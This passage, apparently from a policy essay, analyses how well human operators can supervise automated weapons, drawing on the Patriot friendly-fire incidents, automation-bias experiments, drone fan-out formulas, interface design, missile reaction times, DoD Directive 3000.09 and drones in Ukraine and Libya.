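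The soldiers had little basis for questioning the classification. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they were inexperienced and had no direct link to their battalion headquarters, which could have told them about friendly aircraft nearby. British defence sources said that nobody had trained them on the likely threat from Iraqi aircraft and missiles. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons, and a crew that knew such an attack was unlikely might have hesitated.

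Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot batteries kept their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired, but the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft could together create such tracks. The two reports must have seemed to confirm each other, but both could have had the same cause.

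The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire by itself. US Central Command's summary, as NBC News reported it in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, suggests instead that the command centre believed it had to launch quickly. Two interceptors launched. There was no missile to find, and the interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 flying back to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

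The inquiries disagreed about whom to blame. Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, but FlightGlobal reports that the inquiry criticised those rules, the criteria for classifying targets, the firing doctrine and the training. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In the F/A-18 case, an American Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch.

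Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army had encouraged them to trust the system without question, reduced their training and experience after 1991, and tested them on rote drills. He had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Since he had predicted the accidents, he had an interest in this explanation, but the Army's board also criticised the rote drills.

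Ding traces the main cause back to Patriot's development process, in which the contractor, Raytheon, received soldiers' feedback only when it was too late to change the design. Training exercises had already shown that Patriot had difficulty telling friend from foe, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Hawley counts excessive trust as a major contributor to the two shootings, which writers often present as textbook cases of automation bias. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, almost no other information, and rules that allowed them to fire. By Hawley's account, the tactical director in the second case never decided to fire, so a more sceptical officer in the same position might have given the same order.

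### Which remedies work

In a later study comparing two-person crews with people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One likely reason is that a warned operator can check each prompt when it appears, but nothing prompts her to check when the machine stays silent. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is therefore right for omission errors but a little too pessimistic for commission errors.

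Two-person crews missed unannounced problems and followed wrong directions as often as people working alone. An army that requires two signatures for each strike should not assume that the second person will catch what the first missed, especially if both are looking at the same screen.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that telling some of them they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. The pilots also tended to remember seeing indications that had not been there. An operator who sincerely reports that she checked the picture may therefore be wrong.

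Hawley recommends long, hands-on training with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to question it. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise helps, though slowly and incompletely. After 2003 the Army taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests when events did not follow the script, so the small changes were not enough. Nobody has tested the full programme he recommends.

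Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. When an alert has worked for years, operators can reasonably take its absence as a sign that nothing is wrong, and telling them to rely on it less does not give them another way of finding out. To address omission errors, the army would have to make somebody responsible for searching the scene without the software's marks and give that person time to do it. It could also change the screen or require checks. Commanders can learn whether any of these measures work only by measuring how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

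Procedural safeguards can also fail when people do not understand how those safeguards interact with the machine. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution after the Tornado shooting, but it created the ambiguous order that led to the second shooting. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more Patriots in that war, but asking the Air Force for permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. In 1991, a single Scud that a Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

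## Staffing and interface design for supervision

Warning operators about automation bias does little to prevent mistakes that the software never flags. An army can also change how many weapons it assigns to each operator and what it shows on their screens.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could keep a proper watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally jumped twice as far. Volunteers watched alone for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not decline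 in this way, and telling volunteers whether they had caught each jump also helped.

Psychologists at first blamed boredom for the decline in detection during long watches. In 2008 Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed the later evidence and concluded that vigilance is hard, stressful work. Volunteers rate watching tasks as very demanding and feel worse after them, and blood flow in the brain slows as they detect less. Other researchers still think that boredom and wandering thoughts explain much of the decline. Giving operators more to do would help if boredom were the whole cause, but giving them more to watch could make things worse if watching is itself tiring.

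An operator who supervises one autonomous drone, and has to act only when something looks wrong, has a harder task than the watchers in Mackworth's clock test. A tractor that the software has labelled as an armoured vehicle is harder to notice than a double jump of the clock hand, and she may go months without seeing such an error. Feedback would help her, but during a mission nobody may know that she has missed something. Half-hour shifts are feasible, but they need at least two operators for each watch, and each has to learn what the other knew when she takes over.

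### How many drones one person can handle

Most estimates start from two quantities. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long a person can ignore the robot before it performs too badly. Interaction time is how long she then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out, a term that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, defined and tested. The usual formula is:

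fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose several drones are searching farmland for armoured vehicles. The operator can leave each one alone for 120 seconds, and then needs 30 seconds to look at its video and the surroundings.

120 / 30 + 1 = 5

If each drone needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention and then flies alone for 120 seconds, she has time to check four others before it needs her again. But supervising all five would keep her busy every second, and it would work only if the drones needed attention one at a time. Several studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone takes up 20% of her time, so four would keep her busy 80% of the time and three 60%, which means she should supervise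 three by that threshold.

If all five drones find a vehicle at the same moment, it takes her two minutes to get to the last one. If each vehicle stays in view for only a minute, she can check two of the five in time.

She also needs time to rebuild the picture whenever she switches from one drone to another. She has to work out where this one is, which way the village lies and what the briefing said about the people there. And she may not notice at once that a drone needs her. Cummings and Mitchell therefore put waiting time into the formula:

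fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here includes both time in a queue and time before the operator notices a problem. Time the operator spends regaining an understanding of the situation counts as interaction time. The table adds up hypothetical delays, assuming they occur one after another.

| Delays included | Calculation | Whole drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
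| 20 seconds to rebuild the picture | 120 / 50 + 1 = 3.4 | 3 |
| Also 30 seconds in a queue | 120 / 80 + 1 = 2.5 | 2 |
| Also 60 seconds before she notices | 120 / 140 + 1 ≈ 1.9 | 1 |

Cummings and Mitchell offer the revised formula as a cautious upper limit on how many drones one operator can supervise, not as a prediction. Its treatment of queues is somewhat crude, because while one drone waits the operator is doing useful work with another. An army could use the formula to see which delay lowers that limit the most, but would need to test real crews before using it to set staffing levels.

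Deciding what neglect time means for a weapon is a larger difficulty. A drone that can search for an hour without help has a neglect time of 3,600 seconds in the engineer's sense, so by the formula one person could supervise 121 such drones. The drones would fly well, but nobody would be checking what they attack. If the purpose is control over attacks, neglect time has to be the time until the operator's information about the place is too old or until the drone could strike something nobody has looked at.

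In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work on its own from how long a person thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. An operator who trusts her drones too much will look at them less often, and the usual formula would count this as a greater capacity to supervise.

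### Simulated missiles and drones

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulator for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. Cummings describes a two-screen display that includes a map of the terrain with every missile and target on it. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and sent them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. The results supported the 70% limit and resemble findings that air traffic controllers do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

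The figure of twelve missiles per person comes from a task in which the missiles steered themselves and participants matched them to targets. Participants did not have to decide whether an object in a picture was a tank or a tractor.

Cummings and Mitchell tested a task closer to an air strike, in which twelve participants, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Once a participant turned to a drone with a problem, solving it took 82 seconds on average. A drone in a queue waited 35 seconds, and a problem the participant had not noticed lasted 264 seconds. Typical unnoticed problems were a drone that flew into a threat area without being redirected, or one that circled because the participant had forgotten to fire. Including the delays cut the estimated number of drones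 one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the screen.

The worst version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes to help participants, but they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is weak evidence. The finding that unnoticed problems cause most of the delay is more convincing, because it held in both quiet and busy sessions and is what one would expect from Mackworth's results.

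*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments on how many drones or missiles one person can control. One operator could handle four or five drones when software helped with navigation and the operator approved each action. The figure reached 8 to 12 in studies with more automation. The review's table suggests that much of this gain came from automating the flying. In the Tomahawk study, which had the highest figure, the missiles navigated themselves, but a person still approved targeting decisions. An army that wants fewer operators can therefore automate navigation before target approval.

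The review's numbers warrant caution because all the experiments used simulators, and in most of them experts judged only by observation whether performance was acceptable. In a later model that counted missed targets and delays, the best number was two to four drones, with clear losses beyond about five.

### Swarms of a hundred

The American research agency DARPA tested much larger groups in mock towns on army training grounds. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. In the final exercise, in November 2021, two trained commanders took shifts directing a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. Software estimated their workload from speech, movement and other measurements, and classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload. The commanders crossed the overload threshold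 frequently but completed their missions.

Adams told Oregon State University that the swarm's commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. Commanders did not steer individual robots. A commander might order the swarm to watch a building, and software would then choose robots with the right cameras and keep them from colliding. The number of robots therefore matters much less, because the commander is supervising a handful of orders.

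The exercise, though, left out the hardest part of controlling lethal force. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot identified each one by reading the code on its tag, so the commanders did not have to judge whether the machine had mistaken a farmer for a fighter. If five groups of twenty armed drones had each searched for their own targets, one person might have kept up with giving one order to each group but seen almost none of the strikes.

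She would also have had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of another swarm in the same DARPA programme, lists five roles: a commander who follows the situation, an operator who turns the plan into tactics, an engineer who watches the network and the robots' condition, a field officer, and support staff. A staffing figure of one person per hundred robots is misleading if it leaves these people out.

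Swarms also change size when robots fail or join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy, but people tended to rate the work as harder after a small reduction than after no change. Accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones. The participants were not trained operators, and software could easily report a missing drone, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge targets. It does give a reason not to transfer eight extra drones to an operator mid-mission when a colleague's screen fails. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical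 to define one swarm size that a person can manage, since the limit varies with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm.

### Judging before the software does

After an army decides how many drones each operator watches, it has to decide what the operator sees when a drone detects something. The simplest screen shows a picture, a label such as "armoured vehicle" and an approve button, all at the same time.

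Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested alternatives with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were correct. Its errors came from failing to recognise the main ingredient, which is similar to mistaking a tractor for a tank.

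Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation of its benefits and, in one version, the AI's confidence as a number. Others used "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before they accept advice. One design required participants to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, another showed them the photograph for 30 seconds first, and a third showed the suggestion only if they asked for it. The table shows the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

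| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The design of the screen barely changed the overall scores, which were 56% and 57%, but it made a large difference when the AI was wrong, which is when an operator is most needed. An army that compared only the overall scores would miss this. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers more than tripled if the design forced people to think. Even then, people followed almost half of the wrong suggestions and did much worse than those who had seen no advice.

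The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so an army could choose whichever one suits the mission. For the farmland drone, the screen might first show live video of the vehicle and the ground around it, a map with the village, and the age of the last report about civilians. The operator would record what she thinks the object is and whether anyone is near it, and only then see the software's label. If her identification differed from the label, the system could hold the strike until somebody had looked again.

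Such a screen cannot make her judgement wholly independent, because the drone has already selected this object for her to look at. It would also not help her notice people the software failed to mark, unless the question about who is nearby makes her search the whole picture. In the West Point comparison, cadets and civilians gave their own answers first and still switched to some wrong answers.

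### Confidence figures and explanations

In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence figure did not do significantly better than those who saw only its explanation. The figure appeared only when the AI was unsure, and a larger study might have found a small benefit. Recognition software often stays confident in unfamiliar conditions, so a warning that the drone has not been tested in dust might be more useful than a confidence score of 91%, although the experiment did not test such warnings.

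Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which adding explanations made people trust and follow an AI more, whether or not it was right. People apparently treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not examine each one. Reading an explanation properly takes effort, and people have little reason to make that effort when the AI is usually right.

Their own experiment cannot show that explanations raised agreement with wrong advice, though it is sometimes taken as further proof of this, because no group saw the suggestions without an explanation. It does show that explanations were far from enough to make people spot the AI's mistakes. The explanations described how much carbohydrate a swap would save and how similar it would taste, which could be sensible even for the wrong ingredient. A targeting program could similarly outline the "turret" on a tractor with a covered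 load. The operator would learn why the software had reached its answer, and that might make the answer seem more plausible.

Information that a supervisor can check against the software's label is probably more valuable to her than the software's reasons for it. If the software labels a vehicle a tank, a thermal image might show a cold engine where a tank's should be warm, or an earlier photograph might show the same vehicle pulling a plough. This evidence can contradict the label, whereas an explanation generated from the software's own answer usually supports it.

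### Pauses, approvals and abort buttons

The 30-second wait worked about as well as the other forcing designs, but participants spent it looking at the photograph without any suggestion. If an approve button instead stays locked for 30 seconds after the label appears, the operator sees the label first and could spend the time either thinking about the picture or waiting for the button to unlock.

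Designers must also choose whether each strike needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which works better. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Ruff and colleagues found approval led to better performance, situational awareness and trust with up to four drones. In a four-drone simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that a veto could improve performance in scheduling and carrying out strikes. Participants had 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing action, and the computer handled everything else.

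These experiments mostly score operators on completing the task. A veto keeps a strike on schedule when the operator is busy, which counts as good performance if the target is correct. But if she has 30 seconds to veto a strike and needs 30 seconds to check each target, and two drones announce strikes at the same moment, she can check only one. The other attacks without anyone having checked its target. Under an approval rule, the second drone would wait, and the worst result would be a missed chance to strike. Overestimating fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, is therefore more dangerous under a veto than under an approval rule, because overload then leads to unchecked attacks.

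Requiring operators to approve plans does not protect against inattention. In an experiment by Dunlap with four to eight combat drones, operators could accept, reject or replace the software's plans. They drifted into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones destroyed more non-targets when automation was higher.

An abort control is still worth having beside an approval button, since the operator may approve a strike and then see a family walk into view. It will help only if she is still watching that drone, and once she has approved the strike she has good reason to turn to the next request. In the four-drone simulation, even participants with the veto screen lost track of drones often enough to lower the estimated capacity by 36%. A screen could keep the target in view until impact and show how many seconds remain in which an abort would work. It could also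 give her one control that stops every drone. Neither the veto studies nor the meal experiment compared abort controls, so these suggestions are inferred from how operators failed and are untested.

### The price of each check

Every safeguard that makes the operator think takes time, which lowers the number of drones she can supervise under the fan-out formula. If giving her own judgement first adds 30 seconds to each check of a farmland drone, interaction time doubles to 60 seconds.

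120 / 60 + 1 = 3

With the added check, an operator can supervise two drones instead of three if she is to be busy less than 70% of the time. An army with 60 drones in the air would then need 30 operators instead of 20. If it adds the check but keeps 20 operators, each will be fully occupied, with no spare time when two requests arrive at once. They will probably hurry the new check or skip part of it.

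Operators may also resist screens that help them catch the AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment, people tended to correct more of those mistakes with the screens they trusted and liked less. Armies usually ask soldiers to try new equipment and say which version they prefer, so they could choose the screen that lets through the most errors. Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. But both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the main ingredient after wrong advice, from under 10% correct to between 26% and 29%.

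These results don't show whether the benefit lasts, because each participant answered 12 scored questions with a given design and the whole session took about 15 minutes. An operator who has recorded "armoured vehicle" a thousand times, and has seen the software's answer match hers almost every time, may choose that answer before she has looked at the picture. One way to slow the growth of this habit is to reserve the long check for places where civilians may be present and use a shorter one in empty country, so that she can tell from the longer check that something is different. This also takes less time overall, but it depends on someone having correctly marked the places where civilians might be.

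## When there is too little time or no communications link

An operator can check a target only if she has enough time and a working connection to the weapon. Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that operators in modern war have neither, because missiles arrive too fast for people to judge and jamming cuts the radio link.

### Nineteen seconds

A ship's radar cannot see a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres, with heights in metres, is roughly:

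distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A ship's radar 19 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27 km away. The missile reaches the ship in 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 30 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew has less time than that to decide, because an interceptor must fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance:

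time to decide = (detection distance − intercept distance) / missile speed − intercept distance / interceptor speed

If the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, the crew has about 68 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile and about 19 seconds for the faster one. The radar needs part of that time to confirm that it has found a missile.

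Against the faster missile, the crew does not have time to fire, see whether the shot worked and fire again. An interceptor launched at the moment of detection would meet the missile 13.5 km out. If it missed and the crew needed five seconds to find out, a second interceptor would meet the missile at 4.5 km, which is too close.

People can react much faster than this. They press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, and a surprised driver usually brakes within a second or two. Judging what an object is takes longer and is less reliable, as the West Point cadets' mistakes with aircraft show. In 19 seconds a trained sailor can confirm that something fast and low is heading for her ship, but she probably can't ask anyone else about it.

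A saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together to overwhelm the defence, is harder to handle. Suppose eight appear at once and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each. She can check four of the slower missiles in time, but only one of the faster ones. If each shot needs her approval, the others get through. If she only has a veto, the ship fires at objects nobody has checked. Eight operators could check one missile each, but they would have to avoid firing at the same one.

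### Switching on the automatic mode

The Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence. If such a gun has a range of 1.5 km, it has five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one, so the captain makes her decisions before the missile comes within range.

She decides when to switch on the automatic mode, perhaps on entering a strait within range of enemy missile batteries. She also chooses which objects the gun may fire at, for example only those approaching from one side, above a certain speed and below a certain height. These settings exclude an airliner 10 km up, but might not exclude a friendly jet returning low and fast. So the crew has to know when aircraft are due and suspend automatic fire before they arrive. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct way to find out when aircraft were due.

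US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or bases with people in them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, a weapon may attack only materiel targets, and an operator must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Exempt weapons must still undergo legal review and testing. The 2012 version had a similar exemption, which ruled out selecting humans as targets.

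The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal robot dog. The new clause does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. A gun guarding an unmanned boat could therefore be exempt even if its operator had ten minutes to decide and no lives depended on the boat.

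### From a ship to a city

People disagree about whether the captain's advance decisions amount to control. The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the law does not require human judgement at the moment a weapon strikes, and that commanders can meet their obligations by limiting the conditions in which the weapon operates unsupervised. Noel Sharkey rejects any arrangement that leaves a person only a veto.

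Nasu has the better case at sea. Before switching on the gun, the captain can think through nearly everything that might match its settings, because the list is short. She is also on board, watching, and can stop the gun if the situation changes.

His argument depends heavily on where the weapons are used, as he recognises. He suggests using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are expected, which would avoid most of the difficulty of distinguishing civilians. Over a city, police helicopters and light aircraft might match a defensive gun's target settings, and the gun's shells and the wreckage of whatever it hits fall on people's homes.

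City defenders may also have more time. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second takes nine minutes to cover 27 km. If buildings hide it until it is 3 km away, the defenders have only one minute. Automatic fire may then be necessary, but the need for speed does not justify it if the defenders have already been tracking the drone for eight minutes.

The argument is even weaker for a swarm sent to attack, because the attacker chooses when to launch and nothing is about to hit her. She may still be in a hurry, because a rocket launcher can hide or the enemy can shoot down her drones. But if a person takes too long to approve a strike, she usually misses an opportunity. People may die later if the launcher fires, but she has less reason to forgo a check than a captain whose ship is 30 seconds from being hit by a missile. A swarm searching a town could also come across far more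 objects that resemble its targets than the captain's gun would at sea.

### Speed as a choice

The captain cannot control the missile's speed, but the navy's purchases and the captain's orders help determine whether she has seconds or minutes to respond. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 km, which leaves more than four minutes before impact even at 900 metres per second. The aircraft is expensive, has to stay in the air and needs a link to the ship, so not every ship can have one.

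If one side automates its defences, its enemy has a reason to build faster missiles or fire more of them, which leaves the defenders even less time. Limiting this by treaty would require rivals to agree on missiles as well as autonomy, and they are far from agreeing on either. A more modest rule could allow automatic fire only in defence against objects, where the argument from speed is strongest. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons is similar.

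Officials who talk about the speed of war do not always mean reaction times. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He wanted to speed up the Pentagon's own process, so his remark is not evidence that operators lack time to judge targets.

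The Autonomous Warfare Command was still only a proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and officials had until October 2027 to work out how to establish it. The US Army planned to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set themselves near-term deadlines.

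### The last 500 metres

The operator of a small attack drone steers it by watching video sent by radio, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link is weakest near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer, far from its operator, and often so low that trees or hills block the signal. The operator may therefore lose the video just before impact, causing the drone to miss.

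Ukrainian and Russian engineers have responded by letting software fly the last part of the flight. Typically, the operator finds a vehicle and marks it on her screen. The software then compares each new video frame with the marked object and steers to keep it in the centre, which requires no radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. At 25 metres per second, the drone would cover that distance in 20 seconds. Dozens of Ukrainian units were using it by October 2026.

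The person has already chosen the object, but during those 20 seconds may be unable to call off the attack if a family walks up to it. Directive 3000.09 classifies such a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target. Older guided missiles that cannot be recalled after launch have the same problem, often for longer.

Other kinds of autonomy leave different decisions to people. Murdoch's (2026) *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* describes Russian drones that find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures when Ukraine jams satellite signals. This helps a drone reach its destination but does not choose a target. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, blurs this difference in the title *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, since a drone that can fly without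 GPS may still be unable to choose targets.

Last-stage guidance becomes harder to classify when the software can also find a target again after losing sight of it. If a marked truck drives behind a barn and a similar one comes out on the other side, the drone may follow the second truck, which the software selected and the operator did not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to integrate AI into weapons. The clearest case is a drone that looks for any tank of one model, which is autonomous under both the directive and the Geneva chair's reading.

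There is less evidence that drones in Ukraine find their own targets. In June 2026, Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew the drones manually to the target, and suggested that full autonomy was hardly desirable militarily even if it was technically possible. That autumn, however, an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that an operator guides to an area and that searches for the target itself if the link fails. Another expert interviewed for the piece thought that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every published video of Ukrainian long-range strikes on Russian supplies. But a video of a strike does not normally show who or what chose the target.

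The two accounts may describe different drones. A short-range drone loses contact for seconds, while one sent 200 km at 50 metres per second flies for more than an hour and may have no link for most of it. One of UNN's experts warned that an error on such a flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, and expected armies to keep human operators at least in the medium term. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that the human decides how to use the tool. He has an interest in that answer, which is accurate when an operator marks a vehicle but much less informative when the drone chooses one.

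### A cable instead of a radio

Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Video and commands travel through the fibre, so neither jammers nor hills can block them. The operator can watch the target until impact and steer the drone away if she sees a child.

The spool of fibre adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives or batteries. Common versions reach about 10 to 20 km, although longer ones exist. The fibre can snag or break, and the enemy may be able to follow it back to the operator. Many drones flying close together could also tangle their fibres. Directive 3000.09 does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably does not cover a drone steered through a fibre.

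Fibre-optic cable weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to let drones finish attacks alone. At short range, an army can often use cable to keep the operator connected if it accepts a heavier or less agile drone. This doesn't work for a target 200 km away, but such a target is often a building, which a person can select before launch.

### Libya in 2020

The best-known report of drones attacking without a link comes from Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how Turkish-backed forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. It said that either remotely piloted drones or lethal autonomous weapons hunted down his convoys and retreating troops, without specifying which. Its example of an autonomous weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes close to its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons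 "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The panel's report attributes no deaths to the Kargu-2, although news media treated the episode as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone. Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which weapon carried out any particular attack, and a drone that does not require a link may still have had one. The panel used the phrase "significant casualties" to describe losses of Pantsir air-defence systems, but an article from The Verge in the ICRC's online casebook takes it to mean losses among Haftar's forces.

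The published evidence is also thin. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. Theatrum Belli, a French defence site, notes that the panel worked mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media. The site doubts that the panel could have established that the drones were autonomous without intercepting their radio signals. The panel also used confidential military sources, which outsiders cannot check.

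Turkish officials denied the account. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous military sources said the drones flew to the target area by themselves and operators then decided whether to strike. The head of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, insisted that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack, according to the EurAsian Times. Both had reason to play the story down, since the panel had found Turkey in breach of the arms embargo on Libya. STM's own description of the drone's autonomous mode, as reported by Al-Monitor, resembles the panel's.

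UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that the drones may only have locked on to and tracked targets, and that an autonomous drone looks the same as any other from the ground. Kallenborn, in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), reduces the dispute to whether one operator decided to use the autonomous mode against people. The Kargu-2 probably had such a mode, but nobody has publicly shown that it was used that way.

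Nasu considers the argument over a first death misguided and asks whether the weapon could have complied with the law. He argues that sending a drone after a retreating force, knowing that it cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, may amount to denying quarter.

### What a drone does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact. The table compares four default behaviours.

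| Default | What a person has chosen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abort, by landing or self-destructing | To end the attack | The enemy can defeat every drone by jamming it |
| Return | To end the attack | The drone must navigate without help, and may lead the enemy to its launch site |
| Continue to a target already selected | A particular object, as it looked when the link failed | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians arrive |
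| Search for a new target | An area and a target profile | The software chooses the object, and nobody checks it |

The first two are safest for civilians, provided the drone does not come down on a house, but they are the least attractive to an army that expects jamming. Continuing is easiest to justify when little time has passed or when the target will not move, such as a bunker. The last turns a human-controlled drone into an autonomous weapon mid-mission, and the enemy determines when this happens by switching on a jammer.

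Requiring an operator to approve each strike gives little control if the drones start searching for targets on their own when they lose contact. Suppose an army sends 100 drones under this rule and jamming cuts off 60 of them. If those 60 then search and strike without approval, the rule applies to only 40. A cautious commander would launch the drones only if she would have been willing to send all 100 without a link, and she would limit the area and duration of the mission accordingly.

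The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 explicitly required designers to ensure that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could continue to a chosen target but could not search for a new one.

The 2023 version no longer contains that sentence. It requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or seek further input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it would have to stop if it could not stay within those limits. But losing the link does not itself breach the limits. If the commander approved an hour's search of a particular valley, the drone could keep searching without contact until the hour ended.

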